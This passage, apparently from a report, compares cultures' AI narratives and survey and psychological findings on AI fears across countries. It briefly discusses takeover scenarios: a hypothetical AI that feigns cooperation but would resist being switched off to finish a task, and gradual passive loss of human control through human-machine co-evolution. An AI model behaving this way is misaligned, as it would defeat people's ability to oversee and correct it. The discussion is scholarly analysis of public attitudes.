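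Foreign stories, including *The Terminator* and Japanese cartoons, dominate screens in the region today. Dihal and colleagues repeat the familiar claim that Japanese stories express much less worry about machine rebellion, but this is hard to reconcile with Tezuka's plots.

Their main local example is *Al Nihaya* ("The End"), a 2020 Egyptian television series set in Jerusalem in 2120, after the United States has broken up and Arab states have conquered the city. According to elCinema's *Al Nehaya* (2020), the regime restricts the population, and police raid unauthorised lessons. An engineer called Zain, whose energy-saving plan has been rejected, discovers a robot double of himself that a woman who loves him has been building in secret.

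The Egyptian series *Al Nihaya* does include hostile machines. Its character Zain lives in a future dominated by cyborg clones, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel decries Egyptian TV show predicting its destruction, breakup of the US*. The series also shows a state that rations energy and knowledge. The company that made it has strong links with Egypt's government. Israel's foreign ministry condemned the series for predicting Israel's destruction, so most of the argument over it was about borders rather than robots.

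Other stories from the region are about who holds the data. *Speculative Data Futures* (2019) is a set of three stories by Arab women. In one, Palestinian women move safely around their cities with a map that women made for women. Another is about rebuilding Syria from refugees' memories, collected by chips in their bodies. The third imagines an Egyptian government database of sexual harassment and the ethical problems it causes. Speakers in Cairo raised similar worries about the present, such as the threat of driverless taxis to immigrant drivers in Dubai.

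Religion explained very little. The workshop's only explicit question about Islam and AI was whether a driverless car could comply with Islamic law, and nobody answered it. This weighs against explaining Arab attitudes by Islam in the way that others explain Japanese attitudes by Shinto.

The region also has stories of AI rebellion. The Egyptian Society for Science Fiction, founded in 2012, has published work about automated government, love between people and robots, and AI revolting against humanity.

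### AI as a relative

Four Indigenous artists and scholars from North America and the Pacific think the usual stories start from the wrong relationship. Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, were replying to "Resisting Reduction", a 2017 manifesto in which Joi Ito criticised the belief that computers will be able to solve every problem. They thought even Ito put human beings too firmly at the centre. They propose to treat AI systems as kin, members of a circle that already includes animals, plants and stones, to whom people owe respect and something in return. Three of the authors each work this out from one tradition:

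- Noelani Arista starts from the Hawaiian word *ʻāina*, the land that feeds people and that they care for, and respells it *ʻĀIna*. She objects that developers now treat AI as a tool or slave that adds to their own *mana*, meaning power or prestige. This one-sided arrangement upsets the balance among people as well as between people and machines.
- Archer Pechawis writes as a Plains Cree person. Cree grammar sorts things into animate and inanimate, and a record player is animate while a record is not. A Cree language keeper, Keith Goulet, told him at once how to address an AI that counted as a younger sibling: *nisîmis*. Goulet would accept an AI as a relative, but would not treat it just as he treats his grandchild.
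- Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, points out that in Lakota thought people can't create a spirit. So the film scene in which an inventor gives a machine life makes no sense, though a machine may already have a spirit from elsewhere. AI is also made of minerals, so a decent relationship with it has to include the mines they come from.

Kinship in these traditions is demanding, which distinguishes it from the companion story. Kite's model is the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative, in which a person is expected to give away all their possessions. The authors also write as descendants of people whom scientists and preachers declared less than human, and argue that keeping humanlike slaves corrupts the masters.

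Pechawis says he is "not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet". He fears very intelligent systems that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples, with even less public accountability. Because these machines would have learned exactly what their owners value, more successful alignment would make things worse unless someone first changed whose values they were learning. The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang reaches a similar conclusion, though he blames human nature in general rather than particular institutions.

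Kinship is a less convincing answer to a machine that doesn't return it. The kinship argument draws on the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who wrote of seeking covenants with other forms of life on terms both sides accept. It offers little guidance on what to do with an AI that breaks its covenant or only pretends to accept one. A system that would resist being switched off so that it could finish a task might well cooperate until someone tries.

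The four authors say that they speak for no community, and the idea of AI as kin is contested. When Pechawis raised it at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, most of them opposed it, some vehemently. The guests came from several nations, so no single tradition explains their doubts. One guest later wrote that they were cautious simply because people had already advanced AI as "exploitative, capitalist technology". This objection is to how people make and use AI, and it leaves open whether a machine could be a relative.

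### Singapore's planned future

In Singapore, the most influential story about AI comes from the government. The state has promoted the idea of a "smart" country since the 1980s, first as an "intelligent island" and from 2014 as a "Smart Nation", according to the AI Now Institute. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the government's 2023 strategy moved from showcase projects to putting AI into the whole economy and society. In this vision, AI is more a state-planned utility, like water or electricity, than a character.

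The title of Cheryl Julia Lee and Graham Matthews's Singapore chapter in Cave and Dihal's collection lists three themes: intelligent infrastructure, humans as resources, and futures in which people and machines evolve together. Chen (2022), in *We are as you made us*, links Singapore's interest in technology to its lack of natural resources, which pushes its leaders to look for other ways to grow. The second theme is uncomfortable because people are the other resource a small island has, and a planner may be tempted to upgrade them along with the machines.

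Chor Pharn Lee, an analyst at the Singapore government's Centre for Strategic Futures, imagines a future in which the country is a beautiful "smart garden state" of vertical forests. Life can be bleak in the "shatterzones" outside such "pools of intelligence", so the danger in this future is being left out of the system rather than living under it.

Evolving together could lead to a takeover, even though it sounds gentler than one. If people and infrastructure adapt to each other for decades, there may be no single day when control changes hands, and officials could go on signing plans that nobody could still draw up without the machines. That would be the passive loss of control that the Singapore Consensus describes. The optimistic version assumes that the planners stay in charge, which an expert on loss of control would want to check.

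### Owners, relationships and the machine's own ambition

In these works, the danger comes more often from an owner or a damaged relationship than from a machine's own ambition. Nikunja's uncle dies because he slaps a servant, Birhane's borrowers are in debt to a distant company, and Pechawis fears AI that serves the institutions he already distrusts. One likely reason is that most people in these places use AI that someone else built, and many of their families remember rule by outsiders who also claimed to be bringing progress. Their history already includes a small group with superior technology taking control, so they can imagine a takeover without any theory about what machines might want.

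Another reason is how scholars found the stories. The project behind *Imagining AI* set out to look beyond the Terminator, so the shortage of similar stories in its results partly reflects what its organisers were looking for. The evidence is also thin, coming mostly from single scholars who each read a few works and wrote about them in English for one project. One Bengali author represents South Asia. The Cairo workshop had fifteen panellists, three of them from the Cambridge team, to represent a region with more than 300 million people.

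The project did not cover all the available material. *Binary Bisecting* (Akram, 2023) collects African fiction and poetry about AI, and *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces ten further articles on how people in Asia picture it. A wider search could change the pattern, particularly if it included popular cinema, in which case *Enthiran* would count for more than any of Ray's stories.

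Fear of the owner and fear of the machine also call for different remedies. Local or public ownership would meet much of Birhane's objection, but it would not stop a misaligned system from resisting its new owners. Making AI reliably obedient would remove most of the risk of a takeover, but it would also give the companies and governments that Pechawis fears more dependable tools. Chitti's obedience to Bohra's order at the safety review is a small example of this second problem.

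## What opinion surveys across countries show

Novels can show which fears a country's writers imagine, but opinion polls are needed to estimate how many people share them. In September 2026, two American polling organisations published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other, and their findings seemed to contradict each other. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones in most of the countries, according to a Russian summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. People with positive feelings outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, according to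 *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup tested a similar choice and dropped it. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025 that asked people whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many people didn't want to choose. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried".

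Gallup asked a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so the same person could report being both happy and worried. It asked only people who had heard of AI, and it described AI as tools that write text, make images and answer questions. People thinking of a useful chatbot will sound more cheerful than people thinking of AI spreading through their lives, and neither group was thinking about an AI takeover.

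### Germany next to Japan, Brazil next to the United States

Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries, interviewed mostly by phone or in person between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans, who answered in June. Across countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited.

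In Pew's survey, Americans and Italians were the most worried about AI, with 50% mainly concerned, followed by Australians (49%), Brazilians (48%) and Greeks (47%). South Koreans were the least worried (16%), followed by Indians (19%). The results fit the East-West contrast only loosely, because Germans (29%) were almost level with Japanese people (28%), and Swedes were less worried than Indonesians. Only 16% of Japanese people were mainly excited, the same share as in the Netherlands. Pew did not poll in China.

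Many Indians were evidently more unfamiliar with AI than calm about it, which helps explain the country's low figure. The three answers add up to only 74% in India, so about a quarter of people there gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the United States and Japan did. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI.

### Where India and Japan end up

India looks very different in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*. GlobeScan, a polling company, surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025 and published the answers of Gen Z, the generation born from the late 1990s onwards. Respondents rated the seriousness of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". In both India and the United States, 40% of Gen Z called these dangers very serious, the highest share in any market surveyed. Indonesia and South Africa came next with 39%.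 China and Italy had 13%, and Japan and Thailand had the lowest share, 12%.

India and the United States also share the top of a study of particular jobs. Researchers led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin asked more than 10,000 people in 20 countries how afraid they would be of AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious leaders and journalists. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* summarises the procedure and results:

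1. Participants rated how much each job needs eight human traits, such as warmth, sincerity, fairness and imagination.
2. They rated how well AI could show the same traits.
3. They said how much they feared AI in the job. People feared it more where they saw a bigger gap between what the job needs and what AI can offer.

Average fear of AI was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, with Germany in between. People in nearly every country feared AI judges most and AI journalists least, probably because a defendant can't ignore a verdict the way a reader can ignore an article.

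For *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Morning Consult asked about 1,000 adults in each of 19 countries in March and April 2025 whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. The United States had the second-highest score for perceived threat and China the second-lowest. South Africans were among the most fearful, while Japan and South Korea scored low compared with other rich countries.

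The table sets these results side by side. A dash means that the source gives no figure for that country.

| Source | Measure | United States | Germany | India | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, all adults, 2025 | 50% | 29% | 19% | not surveyed | 28% | 16% |
| GlobeScan | Dangers of AI "very serious", Gen Z only, 2025 | 40% | 24% | 40% | 13% | 12% | 21% |
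| Max Planck Society | Fear of AI in six occupations | among the highest | moderate | among the highest | among the lowest | among the lowest | – |
| Morning Consult | AI as a threat to one's country, 2025 | second highest of 19 | – | – | second lowest of 19 | fairly low | fairly low |
| АПН on Pew's 2026 survey | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71% | – | – | – | – | 76% |

Americans are near the top in every row, which is the most solid finding in the table. India's position depends on who was surveyed and what they were asked. Pew interviewed people at home, including many who knew little about AI, and offered a choice between excitement and concern. GlobeScan surveyed young people who were online, and its question described AI as dangerous. GlobeScan also let people rate every problem on its list as very serious, which someone with many other worries might do.

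The sample matters in Europe too. Italy shares first place in Pew's survey but is level with China in GlobeScan's, presumably in part because GlobeScan reported only on Gen Z. GlobeScan interviewed fewer than 1,000 people per market on average, and only some of them were Gen Z, so small differences between countries mean little.

The East Asian figures may also be affected by how people use a scale. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese people chose the middle answer, more than in any other country. Survey researchers often find that respondents in East Asia avoid the ends of a scale, though the people Pew surveyed may simply have had mixed feelings. GlobeScan counted only the strongest of its four answers, which would make people who avoid strong answers look less worried than they are.

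### Little hope and little fear in Japan

Japanese people are surprisingly unenthusiastic about AI, given their country's reputation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, starts from a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, about 1,000 of them in Japan. Japanese respondents were among the least likely to agree with hopeful statements about AI. Their answers were much closer to those in several Western countries than to those in China.

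The foundation suggests three causes:

- People who expect the economy to do badly tend to see a new technology as a threat to their jobs. Younger workers and people without permanent contracts worry most.
- Trust in government and business is low, and these are the institutions promoting AI. The government wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country, which may not reassure people who resented its earlier push for a national identity card.
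- Few people use AI. Only about 19% of Japanese employees used it at work, compared with 30–55% in other countries with similar data. The foundation notes that low use could be a result of pessimism as well as a cause.

Many Japanese people seem to expect little from AI, either good or bad, which would explain why Japan is among the least optimistic countries in one survey and the least fearful in another. These low expectations fit badly with the idea that techno-animism makes Japanese people warm to machines. A defender of that idea could fairly reply that these polls are about AI, not robots. Gallup's trial participants mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and people who like a fictional robot such as Doraemon may not feel the same way about chatbots.

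Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a later Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from spring 2025. In that survey, 59% thought that AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, but a country's level of excitement was not closely related to its level of nervousness.

In the newest edition, Ipsos (2026), an average of 64% of people in Asia and the Pacific were excited about AI products, compared with 39% in Europe and 29% in North America. Nervousness was about the same in Asia and the Pacific (52%) as in Europe (50%), but higher in North America (65%). The comparison is rough because the Asia-Pacific region includes Australia and India as well as East Asia. Still, it suggests that many Asians expect more good from AI than Europeans do, but are about as worried by it.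 In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years, people were less likely than in 2025 to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Polls about losing control

None of these questions is about takeover. People who fear AI judges or expect to lose a job to AI may never have thought about machines holding decisive power, and people who like chatbots may still think a takeover quite likely.

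The clearest survey question about extinction was asked only in the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 in which 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but the pollster brought up the danger, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still reasonably be somewhat concerned about it.

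Few polls ask about loss of control in several countries. One that comes close is a survey by Public First, a British research firm, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam but not China. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of them put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control". This is some evidence that takeover worries a broad international public. But the finding combines all the respondents, so we can't tell from it whether Vietnamese people raised the subject as often as Germans did.

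There is even less evidence for China. The closest figures come from *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026), an opinion article by a former correspondent for Chinese state television. It cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which concern about AI taking jobs had fallen from about 60% to 39%. The most commonly named risk, at 46%, was that people who rely too much on AI will lose their own abilities. Liu Cixin's story "Taking Care of God" is about this kind of dependence, which can also lead to passive loss of control, but we can't assume the respondents were thinking that far ahead.

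People outside the West do sometimes raise the fear of being killed by AI unprompted. During Gallup's trial interviews, a South African businessman proudly called ChatGPT the fifteenth employee of his company. He also said, "This thing is gonna kill us", because it would know people's weaknesses. One man's answer is weak evidence about South Africa, but his mixed answer illustrates why Gallup stopped asking people to choose between hope and worry.

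### Income, age, trust and jobs

As an explanation for Chinese calm about AI, the fear of falling behind fits these surveys better than Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas do. In Pew's 2026 survey, excited people outnumbered concerned ones in Ghana, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Israel and South Korea. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, and the margin was slight. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that the expectation of job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier survey of eight countries that found much the same pattern. Worry was the main response in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement was the main response in India, Brazil and Nigeria.

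The part of this explanation that rests on memories of poverty has a problem. It implies that older Chinese people, who remember the most hardship, should be the most hopeful, but Morning Consult found that in China, as in the United States, older and rural people were more likely to see AI as a threat.

National income does not fully predict concern about AI either. Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans, though Brazil is not a rich country. Japan and South Korea are rich but score low on most measures of fear. They are the best remaining evidence for a cultural difference, though a much narrower one than a contrast between East and West.

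Using AI more does not seem to make people in rich countries less afraid of it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". This weakens the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's hope that Japanese people would become more positive about AI if they used it more.

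Age explains differences within countries better than differences between them. Older adults were more likely than young ones to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of Pew's 25 countries in 2025. A 20-country study that Brauner and colleagues cite found that age, sex and education were the main influences on attitudes to AI, with men, the young and the better educated more positive. But Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and is not among the most frightened countries. The age gap in concern is also narrowing. According to АПН, the recent rise in concern comes mostly from young people, noticeably in Japan, Poland, Sweden, Brazil and Australia.

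Trust looks like a more promising explanation for the differences between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. People who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In the Stanford report, trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Morning Consult also found that fear of AI was higher in countries with less trust in the technology industry.

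It is hard to tell whether trust in institutions shapes opinions of AI or the reverse. People who already like AI may trust whoever is in charge of it, and a scandal can damage both opinions at once. Japan is again an exception, since its people have little trust in institutions and little fear of AI. Their low trust may explain why they expect few benefits from AI.

Job prospects probably matter as well. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook, and Wei says young Chinese people feel less threatened than young Americans mainly because they have better job prospects. But this doesn't fully explain attitudes in South Korea. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to mean fewer jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor,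 the highest share of any country surveyed. Yet more South Koreans were excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 53% of Australians were mainly concerned.

Stanford's report gives one contrary figure, stating that over 60% of people in South Korea, Japan and four other countries expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The chart beside that sentence covers a different question, whether to put innovation or regulation first, so there may have been an editing mistake. The chart draws on a survey for Google in which Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in autumn 2025.

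### How freely people answer

Chinese respondents consistently sound calm about AI in these surveys, but it's hard to tell how much of that calm is sincere. Morning Consult warns that its question about a threat to "their country" may have drawn more confident answers in China. Admitting to such a threat could sound unpatriotic, especially when the government promotes AI as a source of national strength. Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2019 Chinese study in which heavier media use was linked to a stronger belief in AI's benefits, but not to how risky people thought it was. They suggest that government control of the media may be the reason.

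Wei's figures for trust in AI, 87% in China and 32% in the United States, are too far apart for politeness to explain the whole difference, so at least some of the Chinese optimism is real. But a gap of ten points or so between China and a democracy may not reflect a difference in what people believe.

Roser also left out online polls whose panels anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Stanford's report adds that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. These groups tend to like AI more, so online surveys could exaggerate optimism in countries such as Nigeria.

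### What would separate these explanations from culture

Culture is unlikely to explain the fastest changes in opinion. Nervousness about AI products in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, much too fast to come from a change in Hindu or Buddhist ideas about humanity's place in the world. In the United States, Pew found about two mainly concerned people for every mainly excited one in 2021 and more than five in 2026. Culture could still affect how worried people were to begin with and how they respond to bad news about AI.

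Comparing more countries won't settle the question, because a survey of 37 countries has only 37 data points, and national income, age, trust and economic growth tend to go together. Singapore, for example, is Asian and rich, and its people trust their government and like AI, so it fits several explanations. Researchers would need to measure these factors in individuals, using the same wording and random samples everywhere, and ask separately about jobs, misuse by governments or companies, loss of control and extinction. They should also ask how likely people think each outcome is, because people can fear an outcome they don't expect.

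With data on individual respondents, researchers could check whether a Japanese and a German respondent of the same age, income and trust in government still differ in their views of AI. They could also test Song's philosophical explanation by asking the same people about their views of change and their fear of AI. Surveying immigrant families would also help. If the children of Chinese immigrants in Canada answer like other Canadians, schools and news are likely to matter more than traditions passed down at home.

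A list experiment could get around people's reluctance to speak openly. Researchers give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a fifth, such as "I am afraid that AI will take control away from people." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the fifth. If that share in China were much higher than the share who admit to the fear when asked directly, caution would account for part of the calm in Chinese survey answers.

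Malaysia and Indonesia are among the countries most optimistic about AI, and both are getting richer. If higher income makes people worry, survey answers there should become more like Australians' over the next decade or two, even though the two countries' religions and stories will have changed much less.

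## What psychological studies find when cultures are compared

People who are unsure how they feel about robots may repeat what everyone says about their country. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) worried that this happens in Japan, where people know their reputation for loving robots. In interviews, Japanese robotics researchers had often attributed the country's acceptance of robots to Shinto animism, but none admitted to believing in animism. So MacDorman and colleagues added a method that doesn't ask for opinions.

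### How the implicit association test works

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the implicit association test in 1998. It measures how fast people sort words or pictures with two keys, on the assumption that sorting is easier when things they already associate share a key. In the original experiments, people were faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than with the opposite pairing. A version about robots and weapons has five steps:

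1. Pictures of robots and people appear one at a time. The participant presses E for a robot and I for a person.
2. Pictures of weapons and harmless objects appear. The participant presses E for a weapon and I for a harmless object.
3. All four kinds of picture appear in mixed order. E now means "robot or weapon" and I means "person or harmless object".
4. The keys for robots and people swap, and the participant practises with those pictures alone.
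5. All four kinds appear again. E now means "person or weapon" and I means "robot or harmless object".

Someone who is faster in step 3 than in step 5 associates weapons more with robots than with people. Researchers divide the difference between the two average times by how much the person's times vary, which gives a score between −2 and 2. A score of about 0.15 counts as a slight association, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong.

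People can't hide a prejudice as easily in this test as in a questionnaire, but the test measures associations rather than beliefs. Heavy drinkers showed negative associations with alcohol on the standard test, perhaps because society disapproves of drinking, but positive ones on a version designed to measure personal likes. Similarly, someone who has seen *The Terminator* may link robots with guns without expecting robots to shoot people.

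### Robots and weapons in Indiana and Osaka

MacDorman and colleagues emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University in the United States and Osaka University in Japan. They chose staff because Japanese universities keep student lists confidential. In all, 479 Americans and 237 Japanese people completed at least one of three parts: a test with weapons, a test with pleasant and unpleasant words, and a questionnaire. The pictures were silhouettes, so they did not show race.

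Japanese and American men both associated pleasant words more with people than with robots, with the same average score of 0.40. Both groups also linked weapons more with robots than with people. This link was fairly weak in both, but stronger among American men (0.23) than among Japanese men (0.15). Age made a bigger difference than nationality, with staff over about 44 scoring 0.26 and younger staff 0.14.

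On MacDorman and colleagues' questionnaire, Japanese men reported 69% more experiences with robots than American men did, such as reading about them or touching one. They also felt slightly warmer toward robots, by 0.42 points on an 11-point scale, though both groups felt warmer toward people. When asked directly, both groups rated people as more threatening than robots, and American men felt this more strongly. The researchers suggest that participants saw robots as controllable and people as not, and that the American men felt more threatened by people because Americans live with more violent crime.

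The researchers expected the gap between what people said and how they sorted the pictures to be bigger in Japan than in the United States, because they thought the wish to conform was especially strong in Japan. They found a bigger gap among the Americans. Fear is one possible reason, but American funding for robotics went more into defence, while Japanese institutions invested heavily in social robots, so Americans who link robots with weapons may simply be well informed.

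The study supports only a very mild version of the East-West contrast, and its samples were unusual. Participants averaged about 20 years of education, and 95% of the Japanese group were men, compared with 52% of the American group. The researchers concluded that Japan probably has many robots for reasons other than affection for them. Japanese companies that introduced robots tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them, and the country's many robotics engineers had a reason to find new uses for their skills.

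### The Dutch and the Japanese

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of test on Dutch and Japanese participants, with photographs of real robots and neutral human faces. The study was run twice, the second time with an older Dutch group, and 320 people completed everything. Participants also filled in the Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale, a 14-item questionnaire with statements such as "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people".

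Japanese participants were slightly less negative on the questionnaire, but nationality accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each experiment, and neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference concerned robots with emotions in the first experiment but dealing with robots in the second.

The association test showed a slight preference for humans in both countries, with no significant difference between them. The Dutch preference was stronger than the Japanese in the first experiment (0.33 against 0.19) and slightly weaker in the second (0.25 against 0.29). If Japanese culture made people more comfortable with machines in ways their stated opinions don't reflect, this test should have shown it. But more than half of the 389 Japanese people who signed up, and many of the Dutch, dropped out or left incomplete data, so those who finished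 may not have been typical.

Earlier studies with the same questionnaire had found that Japanese people worried more about robots than Dutch people did. The researchers suggested that Japanese people see more robots and so know their faults. Diana and colleagues found the opposite tendency and also explained it by exposure, since familiarity can make robots seem normal. Both effects are plausible, but because exposure could explain either result, we can't use it to predict which one a study will find.

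### The "Frankenstein syndrome"

The robotics researcher Frédéric Kaplan argued that Western culture treats making a humanlike machine as a transgression in itself, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and that Japan has no such taboo. *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues) explored this idea by asking 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread, and asking which jobs robots should not do.

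About 71% of the Japanese participants volunteered something negative, compared with 49% of the British. About 38% of the Japanese mentioned social or mental harms, such as laziness, unemployment or a loss of what makes people human, compared with 13% of the British. If the fear were Western, one would expect roughly the opposite.

But the answers about jobs fit Kaplan's idea better. Of the British people who named jobs that robots should not do, 71% chose work that needs human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, compared with 41% of the Japanese. The rest mostly ruled out crime and war, which are wrong for people too. So British participants were more inclined to defend a line between humans and machines, even though they sounded less worried.

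The way participants were recruited may have made British attitudes to robots look more positive than they are. Volunteers from earlier robot experiments passed the British questionnaires on to friends and colleagues, who may have been unusually friendly to robots, while many of the Japanese participants were students who filled theirs in after lectures. Three of the same researchers got the opposite result in another study, so the answer seems to depend on who takes part and how the question is asked.

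Syrdal and colleagues also doubt that translating the Negative Attitudes scale makes countries comparable. Its developers started from open-ended answers and refined it on large Japanese samples, so even a perfect translation may cover concerns that matter mostly in Japan and omit those that matter elsewhere. Most studies that compare Japan with other countries have used this scale, which may be one reason their results conflict.

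### Control and connection

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked people what kind of relationship they would ideally have with AI. They drew on a theory from cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to the surroundings and adjusting to them. African Americans are familiar with both outlooks.

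In an online survey by Ge and colleagues, participants read about one of six future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that protects endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it. They then chose between nine pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with "little autonomy" or one with "autonomy". The researchers averaged these choices into a score from 1 to 2, where a higher score means a stronger preference for AI that acts on people and its surroundings. The table gives each group's average results, with the number of people in brackets. The last column gives the effect size, which is the share of the variation in answers that differences between the three groups account for.

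| Measure | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connecting with AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for AI that has influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The Chinese group wanted much more connection than the European Americans, but only a little less control. Ge and colleagues point out that the Chinese average for control was well above the middle of the scale. African Americans fell between the other two groups on connection and influence but did not differ significantly from European Americans on control. Across all participants, wanting more connection was only weakly associated with wanting less control, so it appears that many people wanted both.

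In the individual choices, about 76% of the Chinese participants preferred an AI with autonomy, compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans. And 52% of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that deals with people "on terms made by AI", compared with 20% of each American group.

These results support only limited conclusions. The participants were describing ideals, and a word like "autonomy" may suggest independence of mind in English but only automatic operation in another language. The Chinese participants were also almost nine years younger on average than the European Americans, more often male and higher on their country's income scale. The differences in their answers remained when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

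### A million posts about chatbots

Researchers have also studied what people write about AI unprompted. For *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 753,807 posts about chatbots and voice assistants from American Twitter users and 199,089 from the Chinese platform Weibo, written between July 2017 and January 2023. Of the posts they could sort by topic, 44% of the American ones were about giving an assistant a task, such as setting an alarm, compared with 11% of the Chinese ones. Social exchanges such as joking or flirting made up 17% of the Chinese posts and 4% of the American ones.

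The researchers also used a language model trained on the posts to measure, on a scale from −2 to 2, how closely the names of these products were linked to words for warmth, competence and positive feeling. Chinese posts linked the products more with positive feeling (0.27 against 0.02), but American posts linked them more with warmth (0.90 against 0.22) and competence (1.23 against −0.07). Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans find a warm and capable machine unsettling because it seems too human. They may be right, but the American scores for particular kinds of product were far lower than the overall American scores, so the results seem to depend heavily on which words the researchers counted.

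Legal and ethical worries, a category that included AI rebellion, privacy and patents, made up 1.4% of the Chinese posts and 0.05% of the American ones. This is weak evidence of greater fear in China, because one sample post, which accuses Cortana of plotting "our oppression", is evidently about the character in the *Halo* video games rather than the Microsoft voice assistant named after that character. Censorship also makes the comparison harder. The researchers found a category of political comment in the American posts but none in the Chinese ones. Nearly all the posts were also written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

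### Friendship with a chatbot

Folk, Wu and Heine published a more controlled comparison in 2025, described in PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. In their first study, 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent, rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups put the friend first and the chatbot last, but the East Asian students preferred the friend to the chatbot by a much smaller margin, 1.6 standard deviations compared with 2.85 for the students of European descent. The East Asian students were also less disturbed by a story about someone who felt emotionally connected to a chatbot.

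The second study, of 984 adults (360 in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China), found similar differences. The researchers set out their plan in advance. They also measured some possible causes in each person, which most earlier studies did not do. East Asian participants were more inclined to see humanlike qualities in technology, and this statistically explained the differences. Experience with advanced technology did not fully account for them.

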